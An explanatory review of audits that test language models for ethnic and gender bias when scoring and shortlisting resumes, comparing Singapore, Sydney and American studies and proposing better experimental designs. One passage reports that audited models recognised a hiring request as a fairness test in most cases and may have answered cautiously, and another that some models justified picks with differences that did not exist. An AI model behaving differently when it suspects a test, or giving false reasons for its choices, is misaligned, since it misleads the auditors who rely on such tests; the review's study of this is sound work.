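Tan and colleagues found no clear pattern in disparity by developer or model size. Google's five models covered almost the whole range of disparities, and Alibaba's largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had about twice the disparity of its 8-billion-parameter model. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did have disparities close to those of other models from the same developer, but with only two or three models from each, this could be chance. An employer would therefore have to test the particular model it plans to use.

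The choice of measure could also reverse that employer's decision. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest disparity, but its average scores differed more between groups than any other model's. Chinese women scored 2.0 percent above its overall average and Caucasian women 2.3 percent below, a gap of about three points on a typical score. Gemma 3 12B had the largest disparity, but all its group averages were within about 0.2 percent of its overall average.

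These results are compatible because disparity doesn't measure the size of a lead. A few very low scores can pull down a group's average without much reducing its number of top places, and a model can regularly put one group a single point ahead while the groups' averages barely differ. Gemma's pattern is the bigger concern for an employer who shortlists only the top scorers, and Llama's is for one who adds the model's score to several others.

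### Scores and shortlists in Sydney

Chen and Xiao tested nine models, and most shortlisted every applicant. This is weak evidence of fairness because the applicants were easy to accept. The other models rejected some applicants, but the differences between backgrounds were well within legal thresholds.

Chen and Xiao compared the scores of minority and Anglo applicants who had the same base resume, and estimated that any common effect was less than 0.13 points out of 100. In the shortlist example, a gap of 0.13 points would mean shortlisting about 101 of every 1,000 applicants from one group and 99 of every 1,000 from the other.

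The top-score rates were too imprecise to use. The order of the backgrounds changed unpredictably from model to model, and the confidence intervals were very wide. There were only twenty base resumes, so each one moved a top-score rate by five percentage points, and a rate of 50 percent had a margin of error of about 22 points either way. With Singapore's 100 jobs, the margin would be about 10 points.

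Chen and Xiao conclude that their screening measures lack the resolution to detect faint effects. That seems right for the top-score rate, but it seems to understate the precision of the scores. The test on the scores can rule out a common effect of 0.13 points, and it would have detected a common effect of one point.

### Why the two cities differ

The findings disagree less than they seem to, because a "common" effect is a difference from Anglo applicants that the minority groups share, and preferences for some of those groups and against others can cancel out. In the Singapore scores, Caucasian applicants were 0.04 points above the overall average, Chinese applicants 0.53 above, Malay applicants 0.24 below and Indian applicants 0.33 below. The Chinese, Malay and Indian figures average −0.01, so Chen and Xiao's comparison would give a gap of about 0.05 points, well inside their limit, even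 though Chinese and Indian applicants were 0.86 points apart.

The two results still differ. Chen and Xiao also describe the score differences between individual backgrounds as very small, and they found nothing like the stable order that Singapore's models shared, which is still unexplained.

The strength of the markers may be part of the explanation. Only a third of the marked Sydney resumes had explicit markers, while the Singapore baskets contained clearer clues on average. If the weaker Sydney markers had no effect on scores, and the limit of 0.13 covers all three levels together, explicit markers could have a common effect of nearly 0.4 points and the overall effect would still be within the limit.

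There is stronger evidence that the language line is a cause, because Tan and colleagues tested it separately. When they changed only the languages, the Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four models they tested. Every Sydney resume listed only English, so no such preference could appear there. American evidence also suggests that models give weight to languages nobody asked for. In the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Alibaba's QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when their Spanish was stronger.

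Which group a model favours could also depend on the country. Chinese people are the majority in Singapore and a minority in Sydney, so a model that had learned to associate professional jobs with the local majority would treat the same person differently in the two cities. But the American results don't fit a simple preference for majorities, since most recent models favoured Black-sounding names or neither group. The obvious test would be to put the same markers on resumes for both cities, but nobody seems to have done this.

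The choice of models probably explains less. Sydney's nine had between 8 and 36 billion parameters, and four of Singapore's eighteen were in that range. Three of those four were among the six with the smallest disparities, but the fourth, Gemma 3 12B, had the largest. Qwen3-14B, which was tested in both studies, scored Chinese applicants about 0.9 points above Indian ones on the Singapore resumes, almost the same gap as the average for all eighteen models.

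On this evidence, the difference in the resumes is a better explanation than the difference in the models, and the language line is the most likely part of the resumes to be responsible. A simple test would be to run Qwen3-14B on the Sydney resumes with a second language added.

### Newer models

Developers have since released successors to the commercial models that Tan and colleagues tested, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the Singapore or Sydney resumes on newer models. The closest evidence comes from two audits from late 2026 that signal groups mainly through names.

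*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white-sounding names on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 1.2 points on a scale of 100, slightly larger than Singapore's gap but too small to be statistically significant in this audit.

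Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank four applicants whose files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, with names from the same group. The models ranked the applicants as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. The hobby or neighbourhood may not have affected the models' judgement, or the models may have recognised a test and answered cautiously. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the two explanations, because every request with otherwise identical files was also recognisable as a test.

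In the audit by Ul Haq and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or region of origin on scores or ranks. No group's average score differed from its reference group's by more than 0.33 points. The audit also found significant effects of similar size in JEV, a model that returns a decision without writing text and gives nearly the same score every time. For example, JEV scored applicants with Black-sounding names 0.24 points higher than those with white-sounding names. The GPT-6 models could have equally small preferences that the audit didn't detect because their scores vary more between runs.

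That variation was large enough to change who made a shortlist of five. Rerunning GPT-6.1 Sol on unchanged CVs replaced about 18 percent of the shortlist on average. Adding a name or a stated group to a shortlisted applicant's CV removed that applicant from it in 4 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the group.

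## Are the models reacting to ethnicity and gender, or to something else in the same lines?

The Singapore models favoured resumes with Chinese markers, but those resumes differ from the others in more than ethnicity. They list Mandarin, which is useful to some employers, and they include more club captain and president roles. Tests by Tan and colleagues make it unlikely that technical hobbies, resume length or the wording of the scoring request produced the ranking. The tests don't establish how much of the Chinese lead comes from the usefulness of Mandarin and from leadership titles, and they provide very little evidence about the gap between men and women.

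### Clubs that teach something useful

A robotics club suggests that an applicant can solve technical problems, and a screener could reasonably give credit for that. Tan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and first reply that the ranking of ethnic groups barely changes between mostly male, mostly female and balanced occupations. Hobbies that suit an engineering job should add little to a nursing application, so they argue that job fit alone is unlikely to explain the ranking.

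The results by occupation suggest that technical hobbies such as robotics did not put Chinese applicants ahead. If they had, the lead should have been largest in the mostly male occupations, since four of those five are technical (civil engineer, process engineer, software engineer and cybersecurity specialist). Instead, it was smallest there. The win rate for Chinese resumes was 1.1 percentage points above that for Caucasian resumes in mostly male occupations, compared with 2.6 points in mostly female ones and 4.0 in balanced ones.

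The activities listed also suggest that the models were not simply rewarding technical pastimes. Seven of the twenty variations for men mention a robotics club, building computers, repairing or modifying vehicles, or setting up audio-visual equipment. Three of those seven are for Indian men, two for Malay men, one for Chinese men and one for Caucasian men, so a simple preference for technical pastimes would have favoured Indian men, who came last in the paired test.

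This reply covers only markers that help in some jobs and not in others. Almost every employer values leadership and reliability, so a marker that suggests either one would raise a group's results in all three kinds of occupation.

Job fit is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gender differences. None of the twenty variations for women mentions a technical pastime such as a robotics club. Far fewer models ranked Chinese men first in mostly female occupations than in balanced ones. A stereotype about who belongs in nursing could cause that drop, but so could a robotics club that is relevant to a data science job and not to a preschool job.

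### The language line on its own

The second reply is stronger. Tan and colleagues made a set of resumes that added only the language line to the neutral resume, with no activities, volunteering or hobbies. They dropped two of the 100 jobs because stray markers remained in the files. Four of the smaller models then compared each remaining resume with the neutral one in both orders, for a total of 3,920 comparisons per model.

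The Chinese version did best with every model. With GPT-5 mini, its win rate was 0.133 above that of the lowest ethnic group, the widest gap of the four. With Mistral Small 3.2 the gap was only 0.008, the narrowest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.051) and Qwen3-8B fell in between. If the models had no preference among the four groups and their results were independent, the chance of all four models putting the Chinese version first would be 1 in 256.

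Tan and colleagues report a far smaller probability, below one in 100 billion for each model, that the four language groups have the same distribution of results. This probably overstates the evidence. In the original baskets, all ten Indian variations list "English, Tamil" and nine of the ten Chinese ones list "English, Mandarin". If the language-only set kept those lines, many of its resumes for a given job are identical, and testing a model on the same text again adds little information. The effective sample is closer to 98 jobs. GPT-5 mini's gap of 13 percentage points is still convincing over 98 jobs, but Mistral's gap is equivalent to turning a tie into a win at one or two of them.

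Leadership titles cannot be the whole explanation, because the resumes in this test have none. The result is also evidence against models simply rewarding the number of languages, because the Chinese version won even though the Caucasian version had the most. A third language may still have helped Caucasian applicants finish above Malay and Indian ones in the main experiment.

Tan and colleagues used the language-only resumes in paired comparisons but not in the scoring test, so there is no equivalent evidence about scores or shortlists. The comparisons also cannot explain any difference between men and women, because their language lines are nearly the same.

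### Is Mandarin a qualification?

An employer may value Mandarin without asking for it. A waiter in Singapore who speaks Mandarin can help some customers more easily. Mandarin is also useful to a company that trades with China, just as Malay is useful to one that trades with Malaysia. A recruiter with no ethnic preference might still consider Mandarin the most useful second language on these resumes.

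GPT-5 mini seems to treat languages as a merit. The Chinese version won 89 percent of the points against the neutral resume, and the gap of 0.133 puts the lowest group at about 76 percent. Every group therefore did much better with a language line than without one, although no employer had asked for languages. Some of this advantage may come from having any extra line, since the test had no version that listed only English.

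If Mandarin helps because it is useful with customers, the Chinese lead should be larger in jobs that deal with the public. The results by occupation are ambiguous. The lead was largest in balanced occupations, which include waiters, customer service managers and account managers, but also data scientists and finance analysts, who may rarely meet a customer. It was smaller in mostly female occupations, but these include nurses and preschool teachers, who also spend their days talking to people. Results for each of the twenty occupations would be more informative than averages for three groups sorted by gender balance.

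A researcher could test this more directly by adding a sentence to each advertisement saying that the job is done entirely in English. If the Chinese lead disappeared, the model had probably been treating Mandarin as a skill. If the lead remained, Mandarin's usefulness at work would be a much weaker explanation.

### Captains and presidents

A club title is a plausible merit in almost any job, and titles are spread very unevenly across the Singapore baskets. Tan and colleagues do not count them, but their appendix lists all forty variations, so they can be counted from there. The first column of the next table counts variations whose activity line gives a rank or office, such as captain, sergeant or president. The second counts those whose volunteering line involves leading, organising, running, teaching, coaching or refereeing, and the third counts those with at least one of the two.

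| Ten variations for each ethnicity | Title in a club | Responsible role as a volunteer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Caucasian | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Indian | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Malay | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The number of titles in the Caucasian basket rises to four if the lead in a school musical counts as one. A stricter or looser reader would classify a few other entries differently, but the Chinese and Caucasian baskets would probably still have more entries that show responsibility than the other two.

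The order of the first column is close to the order of the results. The gaps are also close to what a model would produce if it added one point for a club title and ignored ethnicity. Such a model would score Chinese applicants 0.7 points above Malay applicants on average, because seven in ten Chinese variations have a title and no Malay ones do. The actual gap in the scoring test was about 0.77 points. The same model would score Chinese applicants 0.4 points above Caucasian applicants and 0.6 above Indian applicants, where the actual gaps were about 0.49 and 0.86.

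This calculation shows that titles could produce most of the ethnic gap in scores, but not that they did, because nobody has measured how many points these models give for a title. Any other feature that is common in the Chinese baskets and rare in the Malay ones would explain the gap about as well, including ethnicity itself.

Groups with more titles also did not always score higher. Indian applicants have one title and Malay applicants have none, but Indian applicants scored slightly lower on average. Caucasian women have more titles than Caucasian men and scored lower. Across all four ethnicities, the women's baskets contain six titles and the men's five, so titles cannot explain why men scored higher.

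Tan and colleagues could use their existing results to check whether titles explain the Chinese lead. Three of the ten Chinese variations have no title: the man who does wushu, the woman in the ceramics club and the woman on the netball team. Titles would be a poor explanation if these three scored about as well as the other seven, but would look like a much better one if the three scored like the Malay variations. Ten variations are too few for a precise answer.

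The same breakdown would give a fairer test of significance than the Friedman test, which measures only how much the models agree about the same forty sets of lines. An analyst would compare the spread between groups with the spread among the five variations within each group. If two Malay women's resumes differ as much as a typical Malay resume and a typical Chinese resume, the group averages are weak evidence that the models are reacting to ethnicity.

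### Sailing and dressage

A model that favours signs of wealth could appear to favour Caucasian applicants, because the Caucasian baskets include sailing and dressage. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) uses a list of hobbies that earlier research associates with the upper class, including sailing and golf.

Social class is a poor explanation for why Chinese applicants ranked first. The Chinese men play basketball, fish at reservoirs and do repairs at home, and the Chinese women bake pastries and look after houseplants. If expensive hobbies had decided the ranking, Caucasian applicants, whose hobbies include sailing and horses, would have come first. Those hobbies may still have helped them come second. The language-only test removes the hobbies, but French and Italian may also suggest an expensive education.

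In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested hobbies as signs of class while keeping skills and experience the same. They altered real, anonymised CVs and had committees of language models judge them for jobs such as Java developer and HR manager. In the first committee, three copies of a model played the technical lead, a fellow developer and the recruiter. Candidates who passed went to a second committee, where models played executives. The researchers recorded the scores, arguments and votes, along with a private assessment that the system requested from each member.

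Zhao and colleagues grouped hobbies with two other hints about background, the standing of the candidate's university and the type of city. They compared effects using an index that puts different kinds of measurement on one scale. On this index, the hints affected the committees' deliberations and comparisons between committee designs 2.3 to 7.4 times as much as they affected final outcomes. The researchers conclude that such details affect judgements about ability and fit even when hire rates look balanced.

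That makes class a credible alternative explanation wherever an audit measures scores, as the Singapore study did. It doesn't show how much a hobby alone matters, because the index combines hobbies with universities, and a university's standing may be evidence of ability. The small differences in hiring may also be partly due to lenient committees. In a follow-up experiment, the unmodified system hired 92.5 percent of candidates, so few could have been rejected because of a hobby.

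### Length and the wording of the request

The extra sections differ slightly in length, which might itself affect a model's results. Tan and colleagues calculated the correlation between resume length and result for each model. For win rates, the correlation averaged −0.020 and was positive for some models and negative for others. For scores, it averaged −0.109 and was negative for all eighteen models, so longer resumes tended to score slightly lower.

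These small correlations don't rule out an effect of resume length. If the calculation pools all the jobs, as it appears to, it mostly compares long resumes for one occupation with short ones for another. The differences between ethnic groups are also small compared with the differences between jobs, and a length effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. A better check would compare the forty marked resumes within each job.

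The language-only test gives a stronger reason to dismiss length as an explanation. "English, Mandarin" is only three characters longer than "English, Malay" or "English, Tamil", which is hardly enough to matter on a full resume. The Caucasian lines did not win even though they are longer than all three.

The scoring request included the instruction to "use the full range and be precise", which might have pushed models to invent differences between equal candidates. Tan and colleagues therefore rescored all 4,100 resumes with the same four models as in the language-only test, using two other versions of the request: one without the instruction, and one that replaced it with a sentence saying that identical candidates should receive identical scores.

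| Request | Average disparity, four models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.067 |
| Instruction left out | 0.064 |
| Identical scores for identical candidates | 0.061 |

A Chinese or Caucasian group came first in all eight new runs, and a Malay or Indian group came last in seven. So the wording of the original request did not create the ranking, at least in these models. Asking for equal scores did not reliably help. Qwen3-8B's disparity rose from 3.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's average top-score rate barely changed, from 6.5 to 7.0 percent.

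The second version may have had little effect because the candidates' resumes list different activities. One candidate leads a chess club and another sells cakes, and a model that treats those details as relevant can follow the instruction and still score the candidates differently. Every version used the same resumes, so this check cannot show which details the models were reacting to.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

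A gap between two groups can have several causes at once. Women in an occupation may have less experience than men on average, and a model may also react to their names. Under American law, an employer can try to justify a gap caused by job-related requirements, but has no such defence for one caused by a proxy for race or sex.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) measures the routes separately using path-specific effects, a method from causal statistics. A normal resume audit gives every group the same qualifications, so differences in qualifications cannot cause a gap. The researchers instead built 60,884 artificial American resumes that keep the differences between groups found in the population. They took gender, race, age, state and education from a national survey, estimated work experience from another, and drew names from government records. The resumes cover nurses, schoolteachers,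 software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

The researchers count education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. For gender, the total effect is the average score the model would give if all the applicants were men, minus the average if they were all women. This allows their names, education and experience to change in the way the population data predict. The method then estimates what happens when only one of the routes changes, and divides the total:

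> total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

The direct effect is what remains when qualifications and proxies stay fixed. The estimated effect through either qualifications or proxies can depend on whether the other has already changed, so Yu and colleagues calculate it both ways and average the results.

Here are their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini when it scored software developers from 0 to 100.

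| Route | Men's score minus women's |
|---|---|
| Education and experience | +1.63 |
| Name and state | −0.78 |
| Direct | −0.88 |
| Total | −0.03 |

An audit that compared only average scores would find no gap, but the breakdown suggests that men gained about 1.6 points from their qualifications and lost about as much through the other two routes.

The study covers 120 combinations of model, occupation, resume format and trait (gender or race). Qualifications and proxies both had a measurable effect in 53 of them. Qualifications were the only measurable route in six, and proxies were the only one in another six. In six more, the direct effect and the combined effect of the other two routes largely cancelled out, as in the table.

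The direct effects are hard to interpret. Eighty of the combinations used resumes that had no photograph and did not state the applicant's gender or race, yet 49 of those combinations showed a direct effect. Yu and colleagues think the models inferred the trait from details such as names or education. But a model can react only to what is on the resume, and under their own definitions a reaction to a name is part of the proxy route.

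The more likely cause is a simplification in the analysis. To get stable estimates, the researchers sorted first names into male, female and neutral, and states into four regions. Any effect of a name beyond its category would then appear as a direct effect. Few men have typically female names, so it is also hard to separate the effect of a man's name from the effect of being a man. For the software developers, it is safer to add the last two routes together than to draw strong conclusions from either one.

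Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there are other possible ways to sort details into qualifications and proxies. They have not yet tried the method on a model with a known bias, which would show whether it measures that bias correctly.

For Singapore, the dispute is over whether Mandarin counts as a qualification or as a proxy for ethnicity. The Chinese lead in the language-only test may be defensible if an auditor treats Mandarin as a qualification, but it is discrimination if the auditor treats it as a proxy. The method makes this decision visible but doesn't settle it.

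The Singapore resumes also lack combinations the method would need. No Malay applicant lists Mandarin or holds a club title, so there is no way to calculate from these resumes how the models would have scored one who did.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could easily write the missing combinations by using one type of activity, such as a music group, and varying the applicant's role independently of the group's culture. The applicant would be either an ordinary member or the president of a Chinese orchestra, a Malay percussion ensemble, an Indian orchestra or a school string orchestra. All four presidents would have the same duties, described in the same words.

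Three invented models show how the results would differ.

| What the model rewards | Chinese group, member | Chinese group, president | Malay group, member | Malay group, president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only titles | 68 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Only Chinese markers | 69 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Titles, but only in a Chinese group | 68 | 69 | 68 | 68 |

With the original baskets, all three models would score Chinese applicants above Malay ones. Here, only the first model treats Chinese and Malay applicants alike when their roles match.

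Languages need the same treatment. Each of the eight versions could list English alone, or English plus one of Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. If a model treats Mandarin as a useful skill, adding it should help a member of the Malay ensemble as much as a member of the Chinese orchestra. If it helps only the orchestra member, the usefulness of the language doesn't explain the gain.

The full set would have 4 music groups × 2 roles × 4 language lines, or 32 resumes per job, fewer than the 41 in the Singapore experiment. Using music for some jobs and dance or martial arts for others would keep the result from depending on one odd activity. A gender test would need a similar set, in which men and women have the same roles and equally useful pastimes.

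Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, but with names instead of clubs. They combined different levels of skill, experience, price and reputation with names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each of the resulting 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers against 16 project descriptions on a ten-point scale.

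An Arabic-sounding name changed the score by only about 0.001 points on average, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points. Testing the full set of combinations also revealed that the model treated the same weakness slightly differently depending on the name, which an audit of averages would have missed. Having no track record on the platform lowered the score of a man with an Arabic-sounding name by 0.068 points more than that of a man with a European name, while too little experience lowered it by 0.071 points less. In Singapore, the same analysis could show whether a presidency raises a Malay applicant's score less than other applicants' scores, and compare any ethnic difference with the effect of a year's experience.

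The roles need to be matched carefully. In the resumes of Seshadri and colleagues, a language model wrote nearly matched volunteering for Latoya and Heather Williams, making both women mentors at coding charities. But it also gave Latoya one-on-one mentoring at Meta and Heather a one-month mentoring programme there, which a recruiter might not value equally. Even identical titles can carry different prestige, so people who don't know the study's purpose should first rate how impressive each line is.

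Some combinations will also be rare in real life. Hoffmann and colleagues accept this in their own data because they wanted to isolate the effect of each detail, not to represent real freelancers. An auditor in Singapore would have to accept it too, and so could not use the results to estimate how much Malay applicants lose in practice.

The Sydney resumes have part of this design, with a constant language line and two texts in each category. The difference between two texts for the same background shows how much the activities and wording matter when ethnicity does not change. If the win rates of two Vietnamese texts differ as much as those of a Vietnamese and an Anglo text, the models may be reacting to the activities and wording rather than to ethnicity. Chen and Xiao could roughly estimate these differences from the answers they have already collected.

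## Do American tests with clubs and awards point the same way?

The American results conflict with Singapore's and with each other. Chat models asked to choose between equally qualified Americans picked white men least often. Other researchers tested embedding models, which rank resumes by how closely they match a job advertisement, and found that adding clubs and awards most hurt resumes rewritten from a white applicant to a Black one. Researchers have tested some of the possible reasons for the difference from Singapore, but only on American groups.

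### Declining to choose

Castleman and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise that two applicants are equally good. They took 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology and sales, from the hiring platform Greenhouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote resumes that met exactly the listed requirements, and reworded them to make pairs with the same qualifications. The researchers signalled each applicant's race and gender with a name in 2,224 pairs, and with an award or a post in an association in another 2,224.

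Nine models read the pairs in random order and could pick either applicant or abstain. The instructions told them to abstain if the two were equally qualified, so abstaining was always the right answer. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs on which a model does so:

> discriminant validity = equal pairs on which the model declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

A model that never chose anyone would score a perfect 1. Castleman and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which one applicant had one to three more qualifications than the other. These are the results of four models for software engineering jobs:

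| Model | Declined to choose between equals | Picked the better applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Llama 3.3 70B does well in the first column partly because it abstains too readily, declining to choose even in 26 percent of the pairs that did have a better applicant. Gemma 3 12B, which had the largest disparity of the Singapore models, abstains too rarely. It nearly always finds the better applicant when there is one, but it also picks a winner in 63 percent of the pairs with no better applicant. Some models' explanations described the two applicants as equally qualified and then cited a difference that did not exist, such as better formatting.

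### Awards that name the group

Discriminant validity generally fell when awards and associations replaced names. The next table shows how often the models wrongly preferred applicants from each group over equally qualified applicants.

| | Group signalled by award or association | Group signalled by name |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 14% | 10% |
| White women | 22% | 11% |
| Black men | 24% | 11% |
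| Black women | 25% | 12% |

If each figure covers all the pairs in which a group appears, the models picked a winner in about 22 percent of pairs with names and 43 percent of pairs with awards. The four groups did almost equally well with names, but with awards the models wrongly preferred white men in 14 percent of cases, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups.

These markers name the group openly. One Black applicant is "President, Black Men in Computer Science Association", and one white man is "Chair, European Computer Science Society". They resemble the explicit level of the Sydney resumes, and a model can identify the group without knowing anything about its culture. A Malay woman's hobby of making designer cakes is a much weaker clue to her group.

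The white markers are also less natural than the Black ones. Castleman and colleagues cite real organisations, such as Blk Men in Tech, as precedents for their awards, but the "European Men's Professional Association", which gives one of the white men his award, has no obvious American counterpart. A model might mark down that applicant because the association looks odd or unpleasant. The sample award for a white woman comes from the "American Society of Women in Industry", which doesn't mention race, and white women did nearly as well as Black applicants. The low figure for white men may therefore reflect the invented associations as much as the applicants' race and gender.

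Differences in prestige between the honours are a less likely explanation. In the sample markers for a software engineer, the white man and the Black woman each chair an organisation and hold a "Rising Star" award. Yet the models wrongly preferred Black women almost twice as often as white men.

When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models again selected white men least often overall. GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups, but larger models did not always show smaller differences. Claude Sonnet 4 had noticeable gaps between groups, although it was among the best at identifying the stronger applicant.

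The preference shrank or reversed for one job, a business development post for a German speaker. Castleman and colleagues suggest that the language requirement had some effect. This is plausible because the white applicants in their materials belong to "European" societies, and the sample surnames for these applicants include Schmitt, Koch and Schaefer. A model could treat any of these details as a sign that the applicant speaks German. The same detail would then indicate both ethnicity and a useful skill, as Mandarin does in Singapore.

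When models could abstain, the results by race varied with the job. For nurse practitioners, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black applicant in 37 percent of mixed pairs and the white applicant in 14 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always abstained. For wind turbine technicians, some models slightly favored Black applicants and others white ones. Castleman and colleagues also report that models chose white software engineers more often than Black ones. But their race figures for that job exactly match their gender figures for all nine models, probably because of a copying error, so this finding is unreliable.

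### Ranking by similarity

An employer with thousands of applications may not want a chat model to read them all. An embedding model is cheaper. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The employer can then compare each resume's list, *r*, with the list for the job advertisement, *p*:

> similarity = (r · p) ÷ (length of r × length of p)

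Here r · p means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The employer ranks the resumes by similarity and passes the top few to a recruiter. This process measures only how close the two texts are, not whether the applicant would be good at the job.

Seshadri and colleagues tested four such models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral, on 154 job advertisements. Their measure is exclusion, the share of the top *n* resumes that fall out of the top *n* after an edit:

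> exclusion = top-n resumes that rank below n after the edit ÷ n

Changing only the names on the five best resumes, to signal a different race or gender, pushed an average of 45.75 percent of them out of the top five. This percentage is the exclusion rate, so if two of the five resumes drop out, exclusion is 40 percent.

The researchers then changed the applicants' activities along with the names, using the awards, clubs and mentoring that Command-R had written to suit each identity. Exclusion rose in every direction, averaged over the models:

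| Change to the applicant | Rise in exclusion when activities change too |
|---|---|
| Man to woman | 9.35 points |
| Woman to man | 8.06 points |
| White to Black | 16.41 points |
| Black to white | 2.90 points |

The two gender figures are close, as they would be if any new text shuffled the ranking, but the two race figures are not. The most likely explanation is that the activities written for Black applicants made their resumes less similar to the advertisements. A white applicant's resume would then become less similar when rewritten for a Black applicant and drop out, while a Black applicant's resume rewritten for a white applicant would become more similar and keep its place.

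This could happen even if the model did not react to race. In the pair of product managers described earlier, Heather Williams belonged to a women-in-business society and Latoya Williams to a Black students' association. The word "business" is closer to an advertisement for a product manager than "students" is. If Command-R often gave white applicants activities connected with their profession and Black applicants activities connected with their identity, Black applicants would rank lower and lose interviews because their activities had less to do with the job. Castleman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting the professional field or job title into every group's marker.

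### Typos and missing line breaks

Seshadri and colleagues also made edits that left the implied race and gender unchanged. They replaced names with about equally common names from the same group. They swapped ten characters for neighbouring ones on the keyboard to imitate typing errors, and replaced the line breaks in a resume with single spaces.

Replacing a name with another from the same group pushed about as many resumes off the list as replacing it with one that signaled another race or gender. Spacing and typing errors usually pushed out fewer resumes than name changes did, but still pushed out many. Removing the line breaks pushed 72.76 percent of the top five resumes out of Mistral's top five. Across all the models and list lengths, the spacing edit excluded 28 percent of the resumes that Command-R had generated and 15 percent of those from a public collection.

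Researchers call a model brittle when trivial edits change its output this much. This happens partly because many resumes for the same profession have nearly tied similarity scores. If the fifth resume scores 0.712 and the tenth scores 0.709, an edit that lowers the fifth resume's score by 0.004 drops it to tenth place. The measure also adds to the effect because it counts only resumes that fall. A resume gets into the top five partly because its exact wording happens to score well, and almost any edit will reduce that advantage.

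An average exclusion of 45.75 percent is therefore not evidence of discrimination by itself. Comparing the two directions of the swap gives better evidence, because random shuffling would exclude about as many resumes either way. With names alone, three of the four models excluded more resumes when white names became Black than when Black names became white, and Mistral's did the reverse. The researchers had no similar control for activities. They could have swapped one white applicant's clubs for another's to show how much of the 16.41 points comes from replacing text even when race stays the same.

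The models also favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group in the top tenth of resumes 48 percent of the time, and Black men 4 percent. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group 73 percent of the time, and white women 5 percent. The models in the Singapore test agreed with each other far more.

### From white names to Black names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an earlier study of embedding models, is still widely cited as evidence that AI screeners prefer white applicants. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models built on Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. They put different first names on 554 real resumes, ranked the resumes against 571 job descriptions, and checked which names appeared most often in the top tenth. Nine occupations and three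 models gave 27 tests for each comparison. White names did significantly better than Black names in 85 percent of the tests, and white men's names beat Black men's names in all 27.

These results depend on which names the researchers used. To reflect the American population, they chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black names. When they repeated the test with equally common names, Black names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in 6. The models may have favoured common names more than white ones. Applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, but this possibility weakens the claim that the models had learned a preference for white people.

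Recent chat models lean the other way. Gao and colleagues gave each of their fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names. Only the pairs that get different answers affect the gap:

> gap = (pairs in which only the white applicant is invited − pairs in which only the Black applicant is) ÷ all pairs
>
> GPT-3.5 Turbo: (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percent

GPT-3.5 Turbo treated both applicants alike in 94 percent of pairs. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Seven of those nine gaps remain statistically significant after a correction for testing multiple models.

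Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but their earlier generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. They also suggest that developers have since been moving towards neutrality, based on OpenAI's models, which went from favouring white-sounding names to favouring Black-sounding ones to showing no clear gap. Other developers' models don't follow that pattern. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the newest of the fourteen models and had the second-largest preference for Black-sounding names, at 1.60 points.

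Gao and colleagues used a short, plain instruction, which may understate the gaps in real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Models that had shown little bias with simple prompts then favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men, with gaps in invitation rates of up to 12 percentage points. Every gap that appeared was in the same direction.

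*FAIRE* (2025), a test of racial and gender bias in resume scoring, found an exception. Llama 3.3 70B scored resumes with Black signals 0.35 points lower than the unaltered ones, and resumes with Asian signals 0.36 points lower. The same model showed no clear racial gap in the tests by Gao and colleagues. So even within the United States, the direction of bias can depend on how researchers signal race and what they ask the model to do.

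### Did training cause the preference?

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. To turn it into a chat model, they train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which is called post-training. Castleman and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both suggest that post-training overcorrects for America's well-known biases against Black people and women. Neither team tested this, but two other teams have.

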